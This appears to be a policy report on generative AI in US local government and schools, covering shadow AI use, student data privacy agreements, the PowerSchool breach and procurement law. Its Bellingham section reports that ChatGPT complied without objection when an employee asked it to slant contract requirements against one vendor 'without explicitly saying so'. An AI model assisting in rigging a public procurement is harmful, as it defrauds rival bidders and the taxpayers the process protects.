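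Most staff requests were mundane, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets, summarizing meeting notes and softening the tone of emails. A firefighter asked for made-up medical emergencies to train recruits. But some requests were closer to the work of governing. A Bellingham official pasted in an email from an elderly resident who could not afford his utility bills and asked for "a sympathetic response". Staff had ChatGPT draft a letter from Everett's mayor to a member of Congress about a drone bill, analyse a draft ordinance on tenant protections, and sort public comments on the city's long-term plan.

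Some city staff gave the chatbot confidential information, such as sensitive computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation. The cities redacted this material before releasing the logs to reporters, but the staff had already sent it to an outside company.

Some of this may not count as shadow AI. Both mayors said they encouraged staff to use AI, and Everett paid for ChatGPT subscriptions for four employees who asked. Other staff used the free version. But in the early period nobody had set formal rules for which tools staff could use or what they could enter. Everett's July 2024 guidance told staff to label AI-generated material released to the public for policy decisions, but they did not do so consistently. By August 2025 the city was telling staff to use Microsoft Copilot and to apply for an exemption to use anything else. After that change,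 using a free ChatGPT account without an exemption would clearly be unapproved.

The logs are also incomplete and probably understate use. The request returned no chats from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, had used ChatGPT and Claude in her role, but she was not logged in, so nothing was saved. Several logs end with the user asking how to export a ChatGPT history, which suggests that the cities relied on employees to hand over their own. If an employee had deleted a conversation or not mentioned a private account, a reporter could not tell from the logs. The UNC School of Government warns that chats on free tools may exist only in a browser's temporary storage or a personal account that the employer can't easily reach.

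In the two cities, ordinary staff were using a general chatbot across most of city government years before the rules covered it. The cities were chosen because they answered quickly, so they can't be used to estimate a national rate.

### A chat log that touched a purchase

In one case, a stand-alone chatbot seems to have influenced a formal competition. Sanford (2026) reconstructed how Bellingham replaced its utility billing software in 2025 in *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract*.

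The employee in charge arranged demonstrations from five vendors, and colleagues came to prefer VertexOne. The employee asked whether Bellingham could skip an open competition by piggybacking on a contract that Kent, another Washington city, was drafting with VertexOne. The purchasing manager refused, so the employee wrote the request for proposals with ChatGPT's help, and asked it for requirements that would "favor" VertexOne over a rival, Origin SmartCity. The employee later asked ChatGPT to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT complied each time without objecting.

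At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document matched ChatGPT's output word for word. Thirteen companies applied in the 13 days the competition was open. The employee also sat on the selection committee, which gave VertexOne 275 points and Origin 190. VertexOne bid about $2.5 million over five years and Origin bid $1.45 million. The mayor approved the $2.7 million contract in June 2025.

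The staff favoured VertexOne before anyone used ChatGPT, and an employee could have written slanted requirements without it, so it would be too strong to say that ChatGPT decided the contract. Lund said the city's initial assessment suggested there was more context than first appeared. The city hired an independent investigator after KNKX and Cascade PBS asked about the messages in December 2025, and it expected a result in early 2026. It is unclear what the investigator found.

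Bellingham's purchasing manager did the right thing, and the city held the open competition that its rules required, but that wasn't enough. The rules covered how the city bought software, and the manager had no particular reason to ask how a colleague had drafted the document. An AI tool that nobody had bought could still influence the purchase of something else.

### Why staff don't ask first

The surveys offer little direct evidence on why employees use AI without approval. The usual explanation is that approval is slow and a chatbot is free, which the San Francisco school district's deadlines for new apps make plausible. Butler blames long procurement cycles but gives no data on how many employees tried to get approval and gave up. The Thomson Reuters report lists convenience, curiosity and pressure to keep up as possible reasons, but gives no indication of how common each is.

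The evidence is stronger that many staff had no approved alternative. In the survey cited by the UNC School of Government, about two-thirds of the public sector workers who used AI had no enterprise tool. Everett's staff were using ChatGPT before they had access to a government version of Copilot. The city's mayor, Cassie Franklin, also pointed to limited money, saying that state law caps the growth of property taxes and that a communications team that had lost staff was the most eager to use AI to produce enough material.

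Providing an approved tool may not stop staff from using unapproved ones, though. In Pitt Cyber's survey, more than half of respondents said their workplace had rolled out something like Copilot, while more than a quarter used personal free accounts. The published figures don't show whether these groups overlap. If they do, some staff prefer the tool they already know. If they don't, the personal accounts might belong to people whose workplace hasn't provided a tool.

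In many places, employees had nobody to ask for approval. When a borough has no policy and its leaders have no stated view, an employee who opens a free account isn't really bypassing an approval process.

### Do bans push AI use out of sight?

Butler claims, as advice to employers often does, that outright bans tend to make shadow AI harder to see instead of eliminating it. This could be true, but the article gives no data for it and comes from a company that sells the kind of approved tool it recommends in place of a ban.

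This question is hard to answer partly because it combines total use and hidden use. Suppose 30 of a town hall's 100 employees use free chatbots, 20 openly and 10 secretly. The town bans the practice, half of the 30 stop, and the other 15 all hide their use. Critics of bans would be right that secret use rose from 10 people to 15, and the town's lawyer would be right that total use fell from 30 to 15. Which change matters more depends on whether the people who stopped were the ones pasting case files into the chatbots.

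Testing whether a ban reduces unapproved AI use would take anonymous surveys before and after the ban, and a comparison with similar places that had no ban. Network data alone would be misleading. When a district blocks unapproved AI, as Chicago's schools began to do in December 2025, traffic to those products on its network should drop sharply whether people stop using them or use them on their phones instead.

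There is only indirect evidence on whether bans hide AI use without reducing it. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, 57% of employees had used AI in non-transparent ways, such as presenting its output as their own work. Concealment is therefore common, but the figure doesn't separate workplaces with bans from those without. Pitt Cyber found only two respondents whose leaders discouraged AI, too few for a comparison. In Bellingham, the mayor's own chats went unrecorded even though the city encouraged AI use, so use can be invisible without a ban. It seems likely that a ban drives some use out of sight, but this evidence gives no good basis for saying that it fails to reduce total use.

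### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that between 15% and 50% of office staff in American local government in 2026 have used AI for work without their employer's approval, most likely a quarter to a third. The low end comes from the MissionSquare calculation and the high end from the share of public sector workers who use AI without an enterprise tool. The two surveys closest to this question, by Thomson Reuters and Pitt Cyber, both found about a quarter, and the true share may be slightly higher because of under-reporting. The range doesn't cover police officers or social workers, who seem to have used generative AI much less, at least when Hoover surveyed them.

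For school staff, a range of about a fifth to a half is defensible, but it is closer to a guess and assumes that teachers resemble other public employees who write a lot. The share could be near the higher end because teachers have long found their own classroom tools, and only about half of the districts that CoSN surveyed in early 2026 had initiatives to bring teachers AI through a productivity suite. It could be near the lower end because free programmes such as ChatGPT for Teachers have since turned some private accounts into approved ones. The evidence above does not support any percentage for students, whose use on phones and home computers does not appear in district records.

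An inventory could narrow these ranges for a single town. The UNC School of Government suggests that local governments ask employees which tools they use, what they enter and whether they use personal accounts. But staff may be less candid with their employer than in an anonymous survey, particularly if a rule forbids what they are doing.

Even a perfect count of users would not measure the risk, which depends on how often people use AI and what information they enter. Someone who once asked a chatbot for a birthday message and someone who uploads case notes every morning both count as one user. In the KPMG and Melbourne survey, 48% of employees had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools, but that category covers both a sales figure and a customer's personal file. Use of AI features added to existing software is even harder to count, because employees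 who don't realise they are using AI can't report it.

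## What does a data processing agreement control, and what does it leave out?

San Francisco's school district had privacy terms, copied from another district, for its free ChatGPT accounts before its board discussed the deal. Such terms are usually part of a data processing agreement (DPA). A vendor can comply with every clause of a typical DPA while its chatbot gives children wrong or dangerous answers. For most clauses, a district cannot easily check whether the vendor is complying.

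### Why schools sign one

The federal Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) generally bars schools that take federal money from releasing a student's records without a parent's written consent. Uploading a class list to a software company counts as a release. To avoid asking every parent, schools rely on FERPA's "school official" exception, which lets them treat a contractor like a member of staff. The contractor must do work that school employees would otherwise do, use and keep the records under the school's direct control, and follow FERPA's limits on passing them on.

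A data processing agreement is the usual proof of direct control, and a teacher who signs up alone can't supply one. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, pledged to align its student data protections with FERPA when it launched a programme for teachers in summer 2026. *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who upload student work without their district's approval might still break the law.

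The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that parents cannot sue under FERPA. The federal penalty, loss of funding, is so severe that the Department of Education seems never to have imposed it. A district that wants to hold a vendor accountable therefore depends mostly on its contract and on other laws.

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for education. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply. Companies now need a written security programme and may not keep children's data indefinitely. They must also get separate consent before disclosing the data to outsiders for purposes that aren't integral to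 the service, which the FTC said include AI training. The FTC left a proposed school exception out of the final rule, so a school's power to consent still rests on guidance.

Many states dictate what the contract must contain. In California, the contract must state that student records remain the district's property, and a separate statute bars school apps from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Formal State AI Guidance Supplementary Document* (2025) lists both laws beside the state's guidance on AI, though California passed them years before ChatGPT. New York requires vendors to provide a security and privacy plan and to report breaches within seven days. Illinois requires a written agreement, which districts must publish.

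In the European Union, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation, including a school or town council, to have a contract with a vendor that processes personal data for it. The contract must commit the vendor to following documented instructions, keeping the data confidential and secure, deleting or returning it, and allowing audits. The vendor also needs permission to bring in subcontractors.

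American local governments outside schools have no equivalent. Federal rules cover certain records, such as health data and criminal justice files, and most states have a law on reporting breaches. But if a resident tells a city's permit chatbot about her divorce, no federal law requires a data processing agreement between the city and the vendor. Whether she has any protection depends on the city's own contract template.

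### The standard agreement, clause by clause

The National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA), from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, is the nearest thing to a national contract for schools. The consortium released the first version in 2020 because districts and vendors struggled to write agreements that met federal and state requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches*. The current version, 2.2, dates from 19 November 2025. By the consortium's count, districts and vendors have signed more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016, according to *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* in EdLaw's online reference on school technology law. That count must include older state forms, because it starts four years before the national version existed.

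The table lists the main promises in version 2.2, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with members of the consortium (Williams, in *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*). The last two columns are inferences from the wording.

| Clause | What the vendor promises | What a violation might look like | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | To use student data only for the listed services or on the district's instructions | It mines essays to design a different product | Its own staff |
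| Ownership | That student data, including pupils' own work, stays the district's property | It won't hand over records, or claims rights in an essay | The district, when it asks for the data |
| No sale or disclosure | Not to sell student data, or share it outside listed exceptions | A marketing company receives names and grades | Parents who get odd mail, or researchers who inspect the app's traffic |
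| Advertising and profiles | Not to target adverts or build profiles for other purposes | A weak reader sees adverts for tutoring | Students and parents, for adverts only |
| Subprocessors | To bind its own suppliers to equally strict terms | A hosting or AI company works under looser terms | The vendor and that supplier |
| De-identified data | Not to work out whose data it is | It links "anonymous" essays back to names | Almost nobody outside the company |
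| Breach notice | To tell the district within 72 hours of confirming a breach | It waits for weeks | The district, afterwards |
| Security audit | To run an audit or assessment every year and share the report | It runs none, or withholds the report | The district, if it asks |
| Deletion | To delete data within 60 days of a written request or of termination | Old records sit in a forgotten database | Usually nobody, until a thief finds them |

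A district can easily test a vendor's promise only if it requires the vendor to hand something over, such as a report or a copy of the district's data. The evidence for the other promises is on the vendor's servers. The annual audit is of limited help because the vendor arranges it and may redact the report, and the audit has to examine only security. A vendor could pass it while using student essays for a purpose the district never allowed.

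The 60-day deadline for deleting data starts when the district requests deletion in writing or the contract is terminated. If the contract lapses instead, as free pilots tend to do when staff lose interest, the vendor can delete the data on its own schedule unless the district sends a written request. Small offices can easily forget to send one.

### Training AI on student data

Version 2.2 of the NDPA appeared three years after ChatGPT but has no clause on AI or on training models with student data. According to EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard*, the text does not include terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning."

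The purpose limit probably stops a vendor from training a general chatbot on identifiable student work, because the vendor doesn't need to do that to provide the service. But a vendor that strips out names and other identifying details may use what remains for "research, development, and improvement" of its educational products. It could reasonably argue that this includes training a model on a million de-identified essays.

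Students may still be identifiable from anonymous essays. Sparks gives the example of a student's essay about a family fight on holiday in Maine, a teacher's notes on a reading group for a type of dyslexia, and another teacher's request for help with a letter to a child whose parents are divorcing after that holiday. Together, these could reveal the student's identity and disability, and the parents' divorce. Studies have found that current models can often re-identify people by combining such clues, though none has used student data.

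Some states and districts fill the gap with an addendum. Colorado's, in Acadience Learning's *Student Data Privacy Agreement* (2026), forbids the vendor to use student data to train AI. That is a gain, but if a district added the same sentence to version 2.2, it would not cover de-identified data, because Williams excludes such data from the definition of student data.

CITE's *AI Addendum* (2024), from California's association of school technology staff, is a tick-box form that lists 16 types of AI, eight purposes and the kinds of student data involved, including health and biometric data. A vendor that uses a chatbot to grade the essays of students with disabilities would tick several boxes. The district would then know that the software does this, but not how well. The most useful box is probably "No AI used at this time", because a vendor that ticks it must tell the district immediately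 if that changes.

Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum* goes further by requiring vendors to describe which AI models a product uses, where the training data came from and how they improve the model. A reviewer could use those answers to check, for instance, whether the model's developer has published safety tests.

### The general offer

Few districts negotiate these terms themselves, because the NDPA includes a form called the General Offer of Privacy Terms. By signing it, the vendor offers the same terms to other districts, which accept by signing as well.

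In May 2026, Delta County, a school district in Colorado, signed a contract with Acadience Learning, which sells reading assessments. The contract adopts the terms that the company had agreed a year earlier with Perrysburg, a district in Ohio, on a form written for ten states, and adds Colorado's requirements. Another district can now get all of these terms by signing a short acceptance.

The offer covers only privacy protections, so each district still needs its own contract for price and service. Acadience can withdraw it after three years, or earlier if privacy law or the products change materially. A district that joins late gets less than the full three years, because its terms last only as long as Delta County's agreement.

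The consortium also runs a public registry of signed agreements, searchable by district and vendor. EdLaw's *Student Data Privacy Consortium (SDPC)* describes it as the place where districts join existing agreements. Joining one saves small offices a great deal of legal work. A parent can look up what a company promised. An entry shows that two people signed a document, but it is not evidence that anyone at the district has tried the product.

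### A homework chatbot that keeps every promise

Suppose a district gives its 11-year-olds a homework chatbot and signs version 2.2 of the agreement with the vendor. The vendor uses the children's conversations only to answer their questions. It doesn't sell the data, show adverts or keep de-identified copies. The company that supplies the language model has agreed to matching terms. There are no breaches, the yearly audit finds no problems, and the vendor deletes everything within 40 days of the contract ending.

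The chatbot also teaches some children the wrong way to divide fractions. The agreement sets no limit on errors, and a wrong answer doesn't breach it because the chatbot is still using the data for the listed service. The chatbot also marks down essays by pupils who are still learning English. The vendor has to keep each score secure because it counts as student data, but the agreement doesn't require the score to be fair. A parent could ask the district to correct one score, but nobody has to check whether the chatbot marks down English learners in general.

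If a student tells a chatbot at 11 p.m. that she wants to hurt herself, and it suggests getting back to fractions, the agreement does not require the vendor to detect the message or alert the school. The vendor could tell the district, which owns the data. But it could not contact an outside crisis service unless the district gave permission or an authorised district employee declared an emergency. At that hour, district staff are unlikely to be available to do either.

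In November, the vendor replaces the chatbot's language model with a cheaper one. Under version 2.2, the vendor must notify the district when it adds a product or collects a new kind of data, and the district then has 30 days to object before the change takes effect in the contract. The new model runs in the same chatbot and uses the same data, so the vendor doesn't have to notify the district, even if the replies get much worse.

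The NDPA exists to protect student data, so it can be well drafted and still leave these things out. A district can put accuracy and safety terms in its main contract with the vendor, where they won't conflict with the DPA. But a busy office may mistake the signed DPA for approval of the product. Privacy terms can also make harm harder to find, because a vendor that keeps no conversations has no record of what its chatbot told a child.

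### Terms written for AI

In September 2026 Microsoft signed a contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction that covers several of these failures. The academy is a teacher-training body that the American Federation of Teachers, a union, set up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) requires vendors to test regularly for fairness, evaluate their safeguards on self-harm and violence, and warn students that answers may be wrong. It prohibits them from offering features that simulate friendship or foster emotional dependence. Vendors must give notice of material changes to how the AI operates and let schools manage the settings. They may not train AI on student or teacher data, even after removing names, apart from a narrow safety exception.

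Sparks reported that the terms would apply to existing Microsoft contracts from 1 November. Districts still have to ask for them, and Microsoft had 90 days from signing, until 6 December, to make them available. Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet* promises that districts need not renegotiate or renew their contracts. In September the union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI.

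The standard covers generative AI products designed mainly for education. It excludes general office and search products, even when schools license them, so a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot may fall outside it. This is a large exclusion because many districts give their staff AI through such products.

The duties are also mostly to test and disclose. A vendor does not break the agreement just because the chatbot gets something wrong, provided it maintains reasonable safeguards and acts on significant problems it learns of. Within 12 months it must pay for an independent study of how its AI works for different groups of students, but only the academy can enforce this. The standard allows up to 180 days for deletion, compared with 60 under the NDPA, although a district that already has the stricter limit keeps it. Even so, the standard offers more protection than version 2.2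 because the invented chatbot's vendor would be in breach if it had never evaluated its safeguards on self-harm.

### What the PowerSchool breach tested

PowerSchool sells a student information system, the database where schools keep enrolment, grades, medical notes and family contacts. On 28 December 2024 it learned from a ransom demand that someone had copied data from many of its customers. The breach is the best available test of what privacy contracts do when a vendor's security fails, although it did not involve AI.

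The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025), which covers 20 school boards and the province's education ministry, gives the most careful public account of what caused the PowerSchool breach. The attacker used the login of a subcontractor who did technical support from outside the United States. PowerSchool's experts could not determine how the attacker got it. The login opened a support portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, an extra check, such as a code, that makes a stolen password less useful. From the portal, the attacker could enter the databases of schools that had left remote maintenance "always on". An automated script then copied the tables of students and educators. Somebody had used the same login between August and September, but PowerSchool did not catch this in time, partly because it kept its logs only briefly.

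The total number of victims remains uncertain. Plaintiffs allege about 50 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026). The attacker claimed to have data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers. Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026) reported 4,700 affected districts. The breach affected about 5.2 million people in Canada.

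Version 2.2, which came out later, requires vendors to adopt a recognised security framework, but PowerSchool could already show the commissioner audit reports on two well-known security standards. It also requires vendors to list the countries where they store data, but the subcontractor only had access from abroad. The 72-hour notice requirement might have helped, since PowerSchool told its customers on 7 January, ten days after it found out. But the 72 hours start when the vendor confirms a breach, and that date can be disputed. The district must then notify families itself, and no clause makes the vendor pay for that.

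Prompt deletion would have done more, because deleted records can't be stolen. The commissioner found that some institutions had collected more sensitive information than they needed and kept it far too long. Some of their contracts also lacked clauses on subcontracting, security, deletion and audits, according to *IPC Rules*, a summary by the law firm Lerners. Where contracts did include such clauses, institutions weren't effectively monitoring whether PowerSchool complied. *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* reports that Alberta's commissioner found similar gaps.

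### What districts have recovered

In May 2025, after the ransom was paid, extortionists sent new demands to school boards in Toronto and Peel over the same data. K-12 Dive reported that the Memphis-Shelby County district, which had paid PowerSchool $21 million over 12 years, sued that month to recover its costs. A 19-year-old student pleaded guilty to the attack and was sentenced in October 2025 to four years in prison.

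A federal court in California is handling the American lawsuits together. In March 2026 it issued four orders that let parts of the cases by individuals and districts proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026). Districts can pursue their breach of contract claim, according to *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*, a page by KTMC, a law firm that represents them. They argue that PowerSchool promised specific protections, including multi-factor authentication, regular password changes for contractors, and encryption. If that is right, the wording of a security clause matters a lot, because a district with only a promise of "safeguards designed to protect" data would have more to prove.

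As of August 2026, the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and there is no public sign that any district has won damages or a settlement over the breach. PowerSchool agreed to pay families $17.25 million in another case, which concerned a different product, Naviance. K-12 Dive describes the breach litigation as separate and still pending.

Regulators can act without waiting for districts. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement*, Illuminate Education, another school software company, agreed after its own breach to pay a $5.1 million fine and to remind districts to review the data it stores for them. The fine does not reimburse a district for its lawyers or for letters to parents.

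Under version 2.2, a district can also terminate the main contract if the vendor breaches the DPA. The privacy campaigner Haimson (2026) writes in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again* that North Carolina and several districts have dropped PowerSchool. By her count, New York City's schools have paid the company $4.4 million since the company's data breach became public. In late October 2026, the city's education panel extended a PowerSchool contract for reporting absent teachers, although all five parent-elected members voted against it. City officials cited the vendor's "satisfactory performance" on earlier contracts.

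## Which laws tell schools and local governments how to buy AI?

Privacy law shapes the contracts that schools sign, but very few laws address the decision to buy AI. As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifies how an American school district or city should choose an AI product. Texas has gone further than most states by requiring local governments to assess certain high-stakes systems before they deploy them. Elsewhere, the strictest requirements tend to come from narrow laws on facial recognition and surveillance, or from a city's own internal rules.

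Some of these rules apply to the local buyer, so a school board that ignores them breaks the law. Others apply to the vendor, and the buyer benefits without doing much. The rest are voluntary guidance. Lists of "AI requirements" for schools often mix all three.

Rules that bind the buyer also differ in what they require. A law may require a review of each product, or only a written policy, an inventory or a public notice. If it requires only a policy, a district can comply without reviewing any products.

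### Federal buying rules stop at federal agencies

The federal government has detailed rules for buying AI, but they apply only to its own agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees those agencies for the White House, issued them in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and renewals of older contracts after that date.

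An agency that buys AI must involve staff from several fields, such as purchasing, security, privacy and law. They must judge early on whether the system is likely to have high-impact uses, such as serving as the main basis for decisions about someone's access to education or housing. The contract must permanently bar the vendor from training commercial AI on the agency's non-public data without explicit consent. OMB also wants agencies, where practicable, to see products tested in conditions close to those in which staff will use them.

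A city can copy any of this but doesn't have to, and it can't use some of the supporting material. OMB told the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to build an online library of contract clauses and negotiated prices that only executive branch agencies may use. OMB also told the agency to plan public guides to buying AI.

A city that adopted M-25-22 word for word would probably still have no rule for the AI assistant in its office software. OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI if they are widely available to the public and have substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests text would likely be exempt, but one used mainly for its AI would not. The memorandum also does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work.

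The federal government has some influence over local purchases through its grants. Local bodies that spend grant money must follow federal standards on fair competition, which include no test for AI. Since August 2020, they also may not spend grant money on surveillance cameras from certain Chinese companies.

The Department of Education has said little about buying AI. In a July 2025 letter, it told grant recipients that they could spend federal money on AI, for example on tutoring or teaching materials, if they followed each grant's existing rules. *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by J.B. Branch, urges the department and the states to use their existing powers. It calls for statewide buying rules for school AI, impact assessments for high-risk systems and strict limits on predictive policing tools in schools.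 None of these proposals is law, and Branch was still asking for them in June 2026, which suggests that few states had acted.

### Could Washington strike down state buying rules?

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directs White House advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, but tells them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful state laws on "State government procurement and use of AI".

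That exemption applies only to the draft law. Under other parts of the order, the Attorney General must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and federal agencies must consider attaching conditions to discretionary grants for states whose AI laws conflict with the administration's policy. Neither part exempts procurement, so in principle a state could still be sued or lose a grant over its buying rules.

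The order also leaves open whether a school district's purchases count as "State government procurement". The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress from March, is clearer about schools. It asks Congress to leave in place the requirements that govern a state's own use of AI, including in public education. The framework does not mention city ordinances separately.

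Buying rules are also harder to attack in court than ordinary regulation. The task force may argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court generally treats a state that spends its own money as a market participant, free to choose its suppliers. But in 1986, the court struck down a Wisconsin rule against buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that federal law already governed. A rule requiring districts to test chatbots before buying them looks much safer than one banning public bodies from buying from companies whose politics the state dislikes.

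Congress has not decided whether to override state AI laws. In December 2025, legislators left a proposed ban on such laws out of the annual defence bill, according to StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025). The next attempt, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A town's rules on what its clerks may buy would probably remain in force, because they don't regulate model development.

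On 23 July 2026, members of Congress introduced part of that draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's main requirements for companies that develop the most advanced models include independent audits and incident reports. These might give buyers more information about the model inside a product, but they wouldn't govern which products a school buys. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the November elections. By early December, there was no sign that the bill had become law.

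### Texas requires an assessment, for some AI

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964* took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers local governments as well as state agencies. Its strictest duties apply to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are specifically intended to make, or be a controlling factor in, decisions about a person's access to a government service. Software that decides who qualifies for housing aid is one example.

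Local governments must adopt the minimum standards that the state's Department of Information Resources (DIR) writes for these systems. The standards must require an assessment of a system's known security risks, performance and transparency before anyone deploys it, and a new assessment after any material change to the system, the government data it uses or its intended use. Few American laws require this kind of reassessment, which could apply when a vendor adds a feature in an update.

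The act requires the assessment before deployment but not before purchase. A city could sign a three-year contract, carry out the assessment and only then learn that the software wrongly rejects many applicants. The act allows a city to do the assessment before signing, and any sensible city would.

Most AI in schools and town halls also falls outside the definition. Homework chatbots and meeting transcribers don't decide who gets a government service. The act excludes AI for narrow procedural tasks, improving work a person has finished, preparing an assessment, and spotting patterns in past decisions. The case is harder when a clerk asks ChatGPT whether a family qualifies for aid. The clerk may rely heavily on the answer, but a general chatbot isn't "specifically intended" for such decisions, so the duty to assess probably doesn't apply.

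Local governments must adopt a state code of ethics for AI and post a standard notice when they use AI that interacts with the public or is a controlling factor in decisions about access to services. They must also review their own use of heightened scrutiny systems and give DIR the review if it asks. The inventory requirement covers only state agencies, and the duty to carry out a separate impact assessment covers only state agencies and their vendors.

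The act's contract penalty is also available only to state agencies, which may void a contract if the vendor breaks the rules and fails to fix the problem after two notices, each with a 30-day limit. A city needs its own termination clause to do the same. Residents can complain through a web page run by the state's attorney general, who had to send the legislature a first summary of complaints by 30 November 2026.

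DIR wrote the detailed rules after the act passed. It published a draft code in November 2025 that covers all state agencies and local governments that procure, develop or deploy AI, according to *DIR Proposes Statewide AI Code of Ethics for Government Use* by GovTech, a news service on government technology. GovTech later reported that DIR's board adopted the final rules in February 2026. An official estimated at the time that they would take effect around 18 March, according to Citizen Portal, a site that summarises public meetings. The University of Texas at El Paso's *TAC219 General Information* page explains that the rules require humans to be able to review an AI system's inputs and outputs and disable it if the results are harmful or inaccurate.

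School districts count as local governments here. The *Texas K-12 AI Compliance Guide* (2026), a checklist from the education non-profit EdTX, says a district must appoint an AI risk officer, who oversees procurement and certifies risk assessments, and must be able to switch off any AI immediately. The guide cites a specific rule for each of these duties. It also lists a board-approved protocol for vetting AI systems before a district acquires them, but cites no rule for that. Since the act requires assessments only for heightened scrutiny systems, and only before deployment, the broader protocol may be EdTX's advice rather than a legal duty. A district lawyer should check before telling a board that the protocol is mandatory.

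At least one Texas city issued an AI policy before the rules were final. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Summary* (20 November 2025) covers anyone who uses, manages or buys AI tools for the city, and requires extra review and approval for heightened scrutiny systems.

Two other Texas laws from the same legislative session affect schools less directly, and neither requires anyone to review a product. House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. EdTX's *AI Legislation from the 89th Legislative Session* (2025) lists social scoring that violates rights and biometric identification without consent among the banned uses. House Bill 3512 requires AI training, which each district's cybersecurity coordinator must take every year, according to the same document.

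### Other states require policies, or restrict one technology

Ohio's 2025 budget law, House Bill 96, required every school district to adopt a policy on the use of AI by 1 July 2026. The state wrote a model policy that districts could adopt unchanged. A similar Tennessee law, passed in 2024, requires school boards to have a policy on how students and staff use AI for teaching and assignments. Both laws apply to the buyer, but they require only a policy. Neither requires a district to review a product, list the AI it has, or tell parents about a new tool.

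Requiring districts to write an AI policy is likely to produce more rules for conduct, which most districts in CoSN's survey already had. A policy about cheating would seem to satisfy much of what legislators had in mind. A board can still include a product review in its policy, and a district without any rules benefits from having to discuss them.

Some states go much further for facial recognition. A Washington State law in force since July 2021 applies to state and local agencies. Before an agency buys or uses a facial recognition service, it must file a notice of intent and produce a report on what the system does, how accurate it is and how the agency will use it. The agency must also require the vendor to enable independent testing, including tests for unequal performance between groups of people. If the system will help make decisions with legal effects on people, the agency must test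 it under the conditions in which it will be used. Colorado passed a similar law in 2022.

In September 2023, New York's education commissioner prohibited schools from buying or using facial recognition, so districts there don't have to assess the technology or vendors' claims about it. A ban works well when legislators can name the technology in advance, which is hard to do for a chatbot that can both help with fractions and give medical advice.

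Colorado's better-known AI law mainly regulates companies, and neither of its two versions is a purchasing law. The 2024 version would have required developers of AI for important decisions, including ones about education and government services, to give customers documentation about training data, testing and known limitations. That would have helped districts without the bargaining power to demand it. The legislature postponed the law, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement keeps a duty to give customers documentation but drops much of the original, including the impact assessments. A school that wants to rely on it should check whether it covers the school's vendor and use.

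### City rules reach free tools

Some of the most useful buying rules are internal policies that city officials issue to staff. They are quick to write and change, and they can cover free tools as easily as expensive ones. But they have less force than an ordinance, because residents usually can't sue over a breach and the next city manager can drop the policy without a public vote.

Seattle's generative AI policy, issued in November 2023, requires staff to submit new software for approval even if it is free or part of a pilot. Chapel Hill similarly routes AI services through its normal software approval process, according to the UNC School of Government.

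San José requires an AI review before a department buys a system. The vendor fills in an AI FactSheet covering the model's training data, performance and limitations, which city staff use to judge the risk. Kim and Kesari, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, recommend that states follow San José and Colorado in adopting reviews that vary with risk, and that they require a fact sheet both when they award a contract and when they renew it. The second fact sheet matters because the product may have gained AI since the first. Under a ten-year contract, though, AI added in the first year could go unreported for nine years.

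A San Francisco ordinance adopted in late 2024 (Chapter 22J of the city's Administrative Code) requires the city's technology department to publish an inventory of the AI that city departments use, with details such as each system's purpose and the data behind it. Residents and reporters can then ask questions about particular systems. The ordinance doesn't require the city to reject a system that performs badly. It also doesn't cover the San Francisco school district, which is a separate public body, so the inventory would not have included the district's free ChatGPT accounts.

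### Surveillance ordinances

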